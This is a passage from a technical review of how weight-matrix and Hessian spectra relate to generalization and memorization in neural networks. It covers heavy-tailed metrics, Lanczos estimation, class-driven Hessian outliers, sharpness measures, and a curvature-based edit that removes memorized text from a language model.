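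The results also suggest that the spectrum contributes to learning. Mason-Williams and colleagues call the benefit of training Σ marginal, but training it along with U and V cut the error from 4.5% to 2.5%. When all three factors were trained, α fell from 249 after the first pass through the data to 34.5 at the end, while accuracy rose from 90.1% to 97.5%. Across networks, however, those with the lowest final α performed by far the worst.

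Networks with all singular values frozen at 1 reached 95.5%, so freezing the spectrum, the paper's suggested explanation, also cannot be the whole reason the fixed-α networks reached only about 90%. Scale may be part of the explanation. With the standard initialization for these layers, the average squared singular value is only about a third, so signals shrink more from layer to layer than when all singular values are 1, and a network with frozen singular values cannot compensate by increasing them.

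### Correlation among ordinarily trained models

Together, the exact changes and these experiments show that an α in the usual range is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good model. They also make it unlikely that a particular value of α causes good generalization, though almost all the training experiments used small networks on an easy task.

α can still correlate with accuracy among ordinarily trained networks, even if someone can build an accurate network with an α of 34. In Martin and Mahoney's contest data, networks of the same depth tended to be more accurate when α was lower. Refuting the correlation would take ordinarily trained models that differ in quality but not in α, or whose order by α doesn't match their order by quality. Some of the surveys and training grids contain such models, and these are better evidence on this question than networks with replaced layers.

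Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they claim in their abstract that these metrics are unrelated to performance or training. In their own digit networks, training lowered the typical α of a 512 × 512 layer from about 9 to about 4, so α is related to training there, even if we cannot tell from it whether the training was useful.

The main proponents of HT-SR do not appear to have published a reply, although the workshop version of the objection dates from 2025. In his November 2026 paper, Martin writes that WeightWatcher makes HT-SR's diagnostics "testable and/or falsifiable". Replaced layers do not contradict his empirical claim about well-trained models, but they undermine its use on a model whose history is unknown.

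A recent paper from the HT-SR side offers a reason to expect a correlation among trained models without assuming that it survives every change to the weights. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a metric from Bayesian statistics that uses only the final layer. With its one free parameter at the best value, the metric is a constant plus

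½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues),

and lower values are supposed to indicate better models. They report that it strongly predicts test accuracy among ImageNet classifiers, Pythia models and Qwen3.5 models. Size may explain part of the result for the two language model families. The formula also gives only limited support to α. It is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, so a heavier tail does not by itself improve the score.

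The derivation assumes that the final layer has the smallest weights that fit the training targets exactly, given its inputs from the previous layer. Training can bring a network close to this condition. Someone can then multiply the hidden units before the final layer by different factors and adjust the final layer's weights to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the new weights are generally no longer the smallest that fit the targets. The metric can change, and the theory no longer applies to the altered network.

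## What Hessian spectra look like and where their outliers come from

The Hessian depends on every layer and on the data, whereas a weight spectrum describes only one matrix and cannot show whether that matrix works with the rest of the network. The Hessian's largest eigenvalues also have a better-understood cause than the tails of weight spectra. In image classifiers, these eigenvalues come mostly from the classes the network has learned to tell apart.

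### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The Hessian of a network with P parameters has P² entries. For VGG11, which has 28 million parameters, storing them would take about 3,000 terabytes. But one can multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without writing H down, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the loss L changes as the parameters θ move in the direction v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε, for a small ε.

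This takes two gradient calculations. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product at a similar cost. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature then estimates the spectrum from such products:

1. Draw a random vector of length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, remove whatever lies along the earlier vectors, and rescale the rest to length one. Repeat this until there are m vectors.
3. Express H in terms of these m vectors. The result is an m × m matrix whose only non-zero entries are on the diagonal and next to it.
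4. Compute the eigenvalues of this small matrix. Each stands for a group of eigenvalues of H, and the squared first component of its eigenvector estimates the group's share of the total.
5. Smooth the result, and average it over several random starts if necessary.

The method works because a random vector's squared components along the eigenvectors of H are equal on average. In VGG11, one millionth of the spectrum is about 28 eigenvalues.

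Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. With m = 90, the estimated and exact densities were almost identical. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one random start took about half as long as training the network. Storing 90 vectors takes as much memory as 90 copies of the model. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, kept only three vectors at a time and computed the largest eigenvalues separately. Keeping so few vectors produces spurious copies of some eigenvalues.

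The number of steps limits how small an eigenvalue one can resolve. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. With 1,200 steps on a small language model, they resolved eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest, but storing the vectors took 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. The amount of data mattered less, since 10 million and 100 million tokens gave practically the same spectrum. *WinQ* (2026) uses only 200,000 tokens for its estimates.

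The choice of ε can also change whether outliers appear. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) found clear outliers in the language model Pythia-160M when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Numerical error from a poorly chosen ε can therefore hide outliers.

### From small networks to modern image classifiers

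Levent Sagun and colleagues computed the first detailed Hessian spectra of trained networks in 2016 and 2017. Their networks had only thousands of parameters. They trained one kind, with two hidden layers of 30 units, on artificial data and another, with a single hidden layer of 70 units, to classify digits. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, with about as many large positive outliers as there were classes.

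Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11 on several image data sets. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectra of ResNets and VGG networks through training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

Some earlier findings depended on the task. Sagun and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues left at the end of training were tiny compared with the positive ones. But on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434 in absolute value, close to the positive sum of 0.449. They suggest that the earlier result came from using small data sets, on which a network can reach almost zero loss.

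The outliers also depended on batch normalization. Ghorbani and colleagues added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. The largest eigenvalues moved far out from the bulk without it but mostly stayed close with it, so a network without prominent outliers may still classify well. When the researchers computed the normalization constants from the whole data set instead of from each batch, the outliers returned and training slowed down. The largest eigenvalue was about the same as with ordinary batch normalization, but it was larger relative to the other eigenvalues.

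### Two sources of curvature

The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts with different causes. Suppose that a classifier turns an input into outputs z₁, …, z_C, one score for each of C classes, and that ℓ is the loss on one example. The first derivative with respect to a parameter is

∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂zₐ)(∂zₐ/∂θᵢ).

Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

∂²ℓ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = Σₐ,ᵦ (∂zₐ/∂θᵢ)(∂²ℓ/∂zₐ∂zᵦ)(∂zᵦ/∂θⱼ) + Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂zₐ)(∂²zₐ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ).

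The average of the first term over all examples is the Gauss–Newton part, G, which is the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The average of the second term is the residual, which contains the curvature of the network itself. With the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian must come from the residual.

For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, ∂ℓ/∂z = p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. So the residual shrinks as predictions on the training data become correct and confident. G shrinks too, because its middle factor, diag(p) − ppᵀ, also approaches zero, so the residual need not become small relative to G. In Papyan's measurements, the residual was never negligible and was sometimes larger than G.

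When Papyan computed the two spectra separately for VGG11, the outliers appeared only in G, and most of the bulk came from the residual. The residual's spectrum was nearly symmetric about zero. Its density fell roughly as |λ|^(−2.7) over part of the range, which rules out the Marchenko–Pastur law and the other classical laws.

### How classes produce outliers

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traces the outliers in G to averages of gradients. The middle factor can be written as

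diag(p) − ppᵀ = Σ_c p_c (p − y_c)(p − y_c)ᵀ,

where y_c is the label vector for class c. Since p − y_c is the gradient that the outputs would receive if the label were c, G is a weighted average of ggᵀ over the gradients g for every possible label. Unlike a covariance, this average does not subtract the mean of g. If the gradients of one class have a common direction, that direction adds a large eigenvalue.

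For example, suppose a network has three equally common classes, and consider only its final layer, which computes three outputs from three features. Suppose also that the feature vectors of the three classes are orthogonal and have length one, and that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and each wrong class 0.1. For an example of class 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs would be (0.8, −0.9, 0.1) if the label were 2, and (0.8, 0.1, −0.9) if it were 3. Their average, (0.8, −0.4, −0.4), contrasts class 1 with both others, while their difference contrasts class 2 with class 3. G has nine eigenvalues because the layer has nine weights.

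| Direction in the outputs, for examples of each class | Number of eigenvalues | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class against both wrong ones | 3 | 0.080 |
| One wrong class against the other | 3 | 0.033 |
| All three outputs together | 3 | 0 |

Real examples of a class also differ from one another. Suppose their features vary independently in 500 further directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, and the probabilities stay the same. This adds 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.0017, which form a bulk. A typical example is now 2.2 away from the mean of its class, which is more than the distance of 1.4 between two class means. But the eigenvalues from the classes are still 47 times as large as those in the bulk, because the variation within a class is spread over 500 directions.

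These are Papyan's three levels: the class means, the differences between possible labels within a class, and the differences between individual examples. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, adds that one outlier is usually larger than the rest because the class means share a component. In the toy case, if each pair of class-mean gradients had an inner product of half their squared length, the three eigenvalues of 0.08 would become one of 0.16 and two of 0.04. The full pattern is one top outlier, C − 1 smaller outliers, a small bulk of roughly C² eigenvalues, and the main bulk.

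The evidence for this account comes from removing one component at a time. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, subtracting the part of G due to class means eliminated the outliers and left two bulks. Subtracting each of the other two levels eliminated one of these bulks. The structure develops during training. Gradients in two ImageNet classifiers grouped by the hypothetical label at first, and grouped by the true class only after about 10 epochs in VGG16 and 18 in ResNet50.

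The number of outliers is of little use as a diagnostic because it reflects the number of classes, which is already known from the output layer. Their absolute size is ambiguous because it depends on the network's confidence. If the probability of the correct class in the toy case rises from 0.8 to 0.98, the largest eigenvalues fall from 0.08 to 0.01. The bulk falls by about the same factor, so the ratio of outliers to bulk stays near 50. This ratio reflects how well the features separate the classes. For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer, Papyan proves that this ratio predicts misclassification. In deep networks, he finds that class means stand out more from the bulk in later layers and become closer to orthogonal.

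Even a high ratio does not show that the network assigns examples to the correct classes. The formula for G contains the network's own probabilities but no true labels, so a network that confidently separated examples into the wrong classes could have the same outliers. Correct labels would make it possible to detect this, but also to measure the test error directly.

### Random spacings without a random density

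Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning*, show that Hessian spectra have a sharp peak at zero and a few outliers. They find that the rest of the spectrum fits neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor Wigner's semicircle, the rounded density centred on zero that is the classical law for a symmetric matrix of independent random numbers.

The distances between neighbouring eigenvalues, however, do follow random matrix theory. To compare them, one rescales the spectrum so that the average distance is 1 everywhere, which removes the effect of the density. In a large symmetric random matrix, the distance s then has a density very close to

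(πs/2) e^(−πs²/4).

This is the Wigner surmise, which is zero at s = 0 because the eigenvalues repel each other. Under it, only 0.8% of neighbouring pairs are closer than a tenth of the average distance, compared with 9.5% for independent eigenvalues.

Lanczos estimates cannot show individual distances between neighbouring eigenvalues, so Baskerville and colleagues computed exact Hessians for small models, including digit classifiers with up to 20,060 parameters, a small convolutional network and a network that predicts bicycle rentals. After they removed eigenvalues indistinguishable from zero, the distribution of distances closely matched the Wigner surmise. In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues assume this local randomness and derive from it how Hessian outliers behave.

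The spacing between eigenvalues has no diagnostic value so far, because trained and untrained networks gave the same result, as did training and test data. The result also shows that a spectrum can pass one test of randomness while its density and outliers have a lot of structure.

### Transformers and their blocks

Transformers and image classifiers have similar overall spectra. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, compared GPT2 and a vision transformer with VGG16 and ResNet18. In all four models, a roughly symmetric spectrum developed into a bulk with some outliers during training. Differences appeared only when they computed a separate spectrum for each block of parameters, such as the query matrix of one attention layer.

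In the two convolutional networks, the blocks had similar spectra, with an average distance of about 0.1. The average was 53 for BERT, 83 for GPT2 and 286 for the vision transformer. A standard Jensen–Shannon distance cannot exceed 1, so only the comparison between these values is meaningful. After pretraining, GPT2's average fell to 19, so training had made its blocks more alike. Matrix size may explain part of the contrast between the convolutional networks and the transformers. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) notes that convolutional networks usually have much smaller matrices than transformers with the same number of parameters.

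The spectra of separate blocks describe the whole Hessian well only if the entries linking different blocks are small. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the links between blocks in the same layer weaken as the number of classes grows, for untrained networks that are linear or have one hidden layer. In the output layer, this happens because the curvature linking the weights of classes a and b is proportional to pₐpᵦ, while the curvature within class a is proportional to pₐ(1 − pₐ), where pₐ is the probability the network assigns to class a. If all C classes are equally probable, the ratio of the first to the second is 1/(C − 1), or about 1 in 32,000 for a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

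Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters by a random vector, then repeated the calculation for each of its 28 layers without the entries that link that layer to the others. The average relative error was 0.94, and the cosine similarity to the correct result was 0.31. If the entries were independent, links about half as strong as the entries within a layer would produce both numbers, because each layer has links to 27 others. Analysing layers one at a time would therefore miss most of this model's response to a random change in its weights.

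Their result for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model is less convincing. The error was 1.21 and the similarity was almost zero, figures like those that two unrelated vectors of numerical noise would give. A layer's own contribution is part of the full product, so the two should overlap at least somewhat.

### When the classes are tokens

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token, but it has tens of thousands of classes. To test how having many classes affects the spectrum, Meterez and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 150 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors.

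With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum changed form at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of the larger eigenvalues lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which computes a score for each token, while the rest were spread over all types of layer roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The class structure thus remains, but the leading group is no longer a handful of isolated outliers, although it still makes up only 0.005% of all eigenvalues. One likely reason is that tokens differ enormously in frequency, whereas Papyan's account assumes classes of equal size.

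With batches of 1,024 sequences, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam's rescaling of each weight's step, which can cancel this part of the curvature at large batch sizes. When they included Adam's rescaling in the Hessian, this model also had extreme positive and negative outliers in the first matrix of the MLP layers. They suspect that these outliers come from neurons that almost never activate, for which Adam divides by a number close to zero. An outlier in a language model may therefore come from the optimizer's effect on a few rarely active neurons and be unrelated to what the model distinguishes.

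Below the leading group, the eigenvalues followed a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue falling roughly as i^(−0.96) for G and i^(−0.65) for the full Hessian. The corresponding density exponents are about 2.0 and 2.5. The first happens to match the supposedly ideal α of HT-SR, but this doesn't support that theory because the two exponents describe different matrices. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) had already reported power laws in trained networks, and *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to large language models.

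The tail that Meterez and colleagues found had the same form at every batch size, and the spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training. That regularity is useful for theories of training, but it means the tail would not have helped to tell these runs apart or to judge whether a run was complete. They studied only one architecture at one size.

Measurements of the largest models are still coarse. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B on short passages from Wikipedia and found very large negative eigenvalues. They suggest that the model has not memorized this text. But OpenAI also trained the model on other data and for other purposes, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a minimum of the loss on these passages. Granziol and Juarev also used only ten Lanczos steps, which by the rule of thumb resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth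 of the largest. That is too few steps to tell whether the spectrum has a leading group with as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary has tokens.

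## Curvature as a sign of generalization and memorization

The number of outlier eigenvalues in the Hessian mostly reflects the number of classes, but the amount of curvature might still show how well a network generalizes. According to the flat-minimum hypothesis, a network generalizes better if its weights can move some distance from the minimum before the loss rises much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces this idea to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1997 defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with roughly constant error.

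One argument for the hypothesis that flat minima generalize better is based on the assumption that the loss on new examples is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 1 along a direction with curvature 200, but by only 0.01 along a direction with curvature 2. Another argument is that one can store the weights at a flat minimum with fewer digits, so the network has a shorter description and should overfit less. Early experiments also supported the hypothesis. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues linked the worse generalization of large-batch training to sharper minima, and sharpness measures predicted generalization best in the 2019 grid by Jiang and colleagues.

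Dinh and colleagues object that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive number a and dividing the next by a preserves the function but multiplies the curvatures within the next layer by a². A large enough a can therefore make sharpness exceed any chosen value. The volume of the flat region doesn't distinguish minima either, because the rescaled copies of a minimum extend without limit and give every minimum an infinite volume.

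This kind of rescaling cannot make a network look arbitrarily flat, however. If h₁ and h₂ are the largest curvatures within the two layers, the sharpness is at least √(h₁h₂) for every choice of a. But once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying the output layer by a large number can also lower the sharpness. The predicted classes stay the same, but the predictions become more confident, which shrinks the curvature of the cross-entropy loss.

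### Measures that ignore rescaling

Several researchers have responded with measures that don't change under rescaling. Adaptive sharpness allows each weight to move in proportion to its own size. It is the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight,

where ρ sets the size of the test. If one multiplies a weight by 10, the allowed movement also grows tenfold, so the result stays the same. This doesn't cover function-preserving changes that mix weights instead of rescaling them, such as those between a transformer's value and output matrices.

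Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on modern networks. They computed it with and without normalizing the outputs; normalizing removes the effect of confidence. The table shows the relationship between adaptive sharpness and test error, which should be positive if flat minima generalize better.

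| Networks | What differed between them | Relationship with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image and text model, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Fine-tuning settings | No useful trend on ImageNet, negative on altered kinds of image |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed | Rank correlation of at most 0.04 |
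| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, optimizer | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on normalization |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | The same | −0.68 without normalization |

The BERT models had almost the same error on ordinary test data, so a weak correlation there is little evidence against sharpness. But on one harder test their error ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness did not predict those differences either. The ResNet18 result is more favourable to sharpness than it looks, because flatter networks did generalize better among those with the same augmentation settings. The trend disappeared only when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled the groups.

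They also give a theoretical reason not to expect a universal measure. Consider a linear model whose i-th coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. For suitably simple data, the average-case version of adaptive sharpness, which averages over random changes to the weights, equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while the worst-case version equals the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) have a sharpness of 4 by both versions, while (2, 2, 2, 2) have an average-case sharpness of 8 and a worst-case sharpness of 2. The first model is therefore flatter by the average-case version, and the second is flatter by the worst-case version. Which model should generalize better depends on whether few or many inputs matter in the data.

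### Sharpness and the step size

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, higher learning rates did produce flatter networks. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, studied this link in its simplest form, full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the training data. Along a direction with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The weights therefore approach the minimum only if h is below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot the minimum but still get closer to it. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and they move further away with every step.

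In their experiments, sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above it, while the loss continued to fall unevenly. They call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, sharpness immediately rose again, stopping near 300. In a VGG network trained with steps so small that sharpness never reached 2/η, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228.

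A sharpness of 200 may therefore result only from the developer's use of a step size of 0.01. The limit also depends on the optimizer. With a common form of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the limit is (2 + 2m)/η, where m is the share carried over and η is the step size. For m = 0.9 and η = 0.01, it is 380, almost twice as high. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

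The link between learning rate and sharpness is looser in ordinary training. With random batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches still lower it. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training as predictions become confident. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) confirms that sharpness still increases in large language models when the learning rate decays. Developers normally lower the rate late in training because doing so improves the model, so a finished model may well be both sharper and better than it was shortly before.

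Curvature is a more natural guide to how a model will respond to later weight changes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models pretrained towards flatter minima forget less during fine-tuning and degrade less when quantized. Larger learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay had similar benefits. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also favours omitting the decay before fine-tuning. The flatter of two models may therefore be the better starting point for fine-tuning, even if it predicts text less well beforehand.

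### Why recent results disagree

Flatness can correlate positively or negatively with generalization, depending on why the networks differ. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them using the loss on a small part of that data. They moved each network's weights in 500 random directions until this loss passed a threshold, then used the distances moved to estimate the volume of the low-loss region.

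| What they varied | Networks with a smaller volume |
|---|---|
| Amount of correctly labelled data (MNIST and CIFAR-10) | Generalized better |
| Number of wrongly labelled examples added | Generalized worse |
| Batch size | Generalized worse |

A small volume could thus mean that a developer used more data or that the data contained wrong labels. The volumes are also hard to interpret because they depend so strongly on distance. In a network with 100,000 parameters, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10⁴³² times the volume. The longest of the 500 distances also dominates the estimate, though Fan and colleagues found the same trends with only 50 directions.

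Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found a similar reversal using sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling between layers. They trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, an optimizer designed to find flat minima. All three often led to sharper minima, along with better accuracy on new images and better-calibrated confidence. Flatter minima went with a smaller generalization gap among networks trained without any of the three, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. They found no range of sharpness that was best across architectures and data sets, and suggest that a sharper minimum can reflect a more complex function that the task requires.

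Studies even disagree on whether networks become flatter or sharper during grokking. Fan and colleagues report that a network learning modular arithmetic moves steadily from a flat minimum to a sharp one. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which preventing a network from becoming flatter hindered it from leaving the memorizing phase, which suggests the opposite. The two experiments measured flatness differently, which may explain the conflict.

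Theorists are trying to define flatness so that it stays the same whenever a change to the weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all weight settings connected by a smooth family of such changes as a single point, and measures curvature between these points. It proves that flatness in this sense makes a network's output change smoothly with its input, and that this smoothness limits the generalization gap if the training examples cover the data well enough. Bounds for ordinary flatness apply less widely. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that one main type exists only for a few settings, such as two-layer ReLU networks, and is still sensitive to rescaling. None of these results gives a cut-off for judging a single large model.

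### Whether learning happens in the steep directions

The steepest directions also once seemed important because most of the gradient lies along them. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the share of the gradient along the Hessian's top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. The share started small but soon approached 100%, and the space spanned by these eigenvectors changed little after the early steps. They suggested that learning may happen mostly within this space, in which case a few outlier directions would describe most of what training does.

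However, the alignment also appeared when the labels were random. A related measure of alignment, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.86 for networks trained on random labels and 0.96 for similar networks trained on real ones. A high value therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful.

Later experiments contradicted the suggestion. The loss stopped falling when researchers restricted each SGD step to the leading directions, but training worked as well as before when they removed that part of each step and kept the small remainder. The alignment also vanished as soon as they switched from random batches to the full data set.

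A loss of ½(1000x² + y²) shows how this can happen. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies in the steep x direction. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5. Noise from random batches keeps pushing x away from zero, and most of each step pushes it back, so the lasting reduction in loss comes from y.

*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* accepts that steps in the leading directions barely reduce the loss, but argues that noise in those directions reduces sharpness. Adding a correction for this effect to full-batch training made sharpness develop more as it does with mini-batches. The outliers may therefore reflect the noise in training more than what the network is learning.

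### Memorization in the flat directions

Directions of low curvature matter for memorization as well. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed such directions from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They used an approximation called K-FAC, which estimates the curvature for one weight matrix W at a time:

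1. Run about 20 million tokens from the training mixture through the model. For each token, record the vector x that enters W and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the output of W.
2. Average xxᵀ over all tokens to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix B.
3. Compute the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues aⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of B, with eigenvalues bᵢ.
4. Take bᵢaⱼ as the curvature of the loss when W changes in the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ.
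5. Write W as a sum of terms cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Keep the terms with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The product bᵢaⱼ would be exact if inputs and gradients varied independently. The method also ignores curvature that links different matrices.

K-FAC averages curvature over many examples, so a direction used to memorize one example can look flat even though, as earlier work had found, the loss on that example is unusually sharp. If only one passage in a million depends on a direction, and the curvature on that passage is 1,000, the average is only 0.001. That is a thousandth of the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage.

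Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers. They then gave the model the beginnings of passages it had memorized and checked whether it still completed them exactly. The table compares this edit with one that removes small singular values and with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to find individual weights to switch off.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity on other text |
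|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature terms removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

A small error rate per token can sharply reduce exact recitation of long passages. The training passages required 48 correct tokens in a row, so a 5% chance of error per token would leave only 9% of them intact. The quotes required just eight tokens, so the same error rate would leave 66% intact. Their fall to 16.1% therefore suggests that the edit damaged recitation in particular, although the 20% rise in perplexity shows some general damage too.

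Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Task | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia questions with a relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

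In one mathematics problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

Low average curvature seems to mark weights that few inputs depend on. These include weights for reciting passages and recalling rare facts, and possibly weights for doing precise arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized the answers to arithmetic problems or calculates them with weights used for little else.

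Their experiment on a vision transformer is cleaner because they knew exactly what the network had memorized. They gave 10% of its training images random labels. After the edit, the network gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

These results show where memorized material sits in models already known to contain it, but they don't measure how much a model has memorized. Merullo and colleagues also needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The edit based on singular values is the most interesting for someone who has only the weights, because the decomposition itself needs no data. It did about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model but worse on the 1B model, where it left 39.6% of the quotes intact, compared with 27.7% for K-FAC.

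Curvature can also indicate that a model is memorizing, though not exactly when it started. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights. The paper treats a divergence between the curvatures for training and validation images as a sign of a transition to memorization. But it also reports that memorization was already high at a peak in its measurements, and that finding the onset would require a better statistic. The curvature at a single image also could not show how many copies of that image were in the training set.

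### What a degenerate Hessian misses

Where the curvature is zero, none of the measures based on the Hessian can distinguish a direction in which the loss is constant from one in which it rises slowly. The losses x² + y⁴ and x², with y between −1 and 1 in both, have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. But lowering the tolerated loss by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the region of acceptable weights by a factor of about 1,000 for x² + y⁴ and only 100 for x².

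Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses this rate of shrinkage to measure a model's complexity. By that measure, x² + y⁴ is more complex than x², although their Hessians are identical. Such cases are common in neural networks. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that continuous function-preserving changes, such as rescaling, always create directions of zero curvature. The loss is flat along those directions, but it may rise slowly along other zero-curvature directions, and the Hessian's zero eigenvalues do not distinguish the two kinds of direction.

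### Which measures need the training data

Only the singular values of the weights need no data at all. The table shows what the other measures require.

| Measure | Original training data | Substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness compared with 2/η | Needed, because the limit applies to the training loss | At best an approximation |
| Adaptive sharpness and basin volume | Needed for the standard definitions | Possible, but the network may not be at a minimum |
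| Curvature gap in image generators | Needed, along with validation images | Not enough |
| Sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues | Not needed | Held-out text works |
| K-FAC decomposition | Used by Merullo and colleagues, without labels | Plausible, but they did not test it |

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* computed the sum of the eigenvalues on held-out text from the pretraining and fine-tuning data. K-FAC might also work with similar text from elsewhere, because it identifies directions used by inputs in general. The text does not need to contain the memorized passages.

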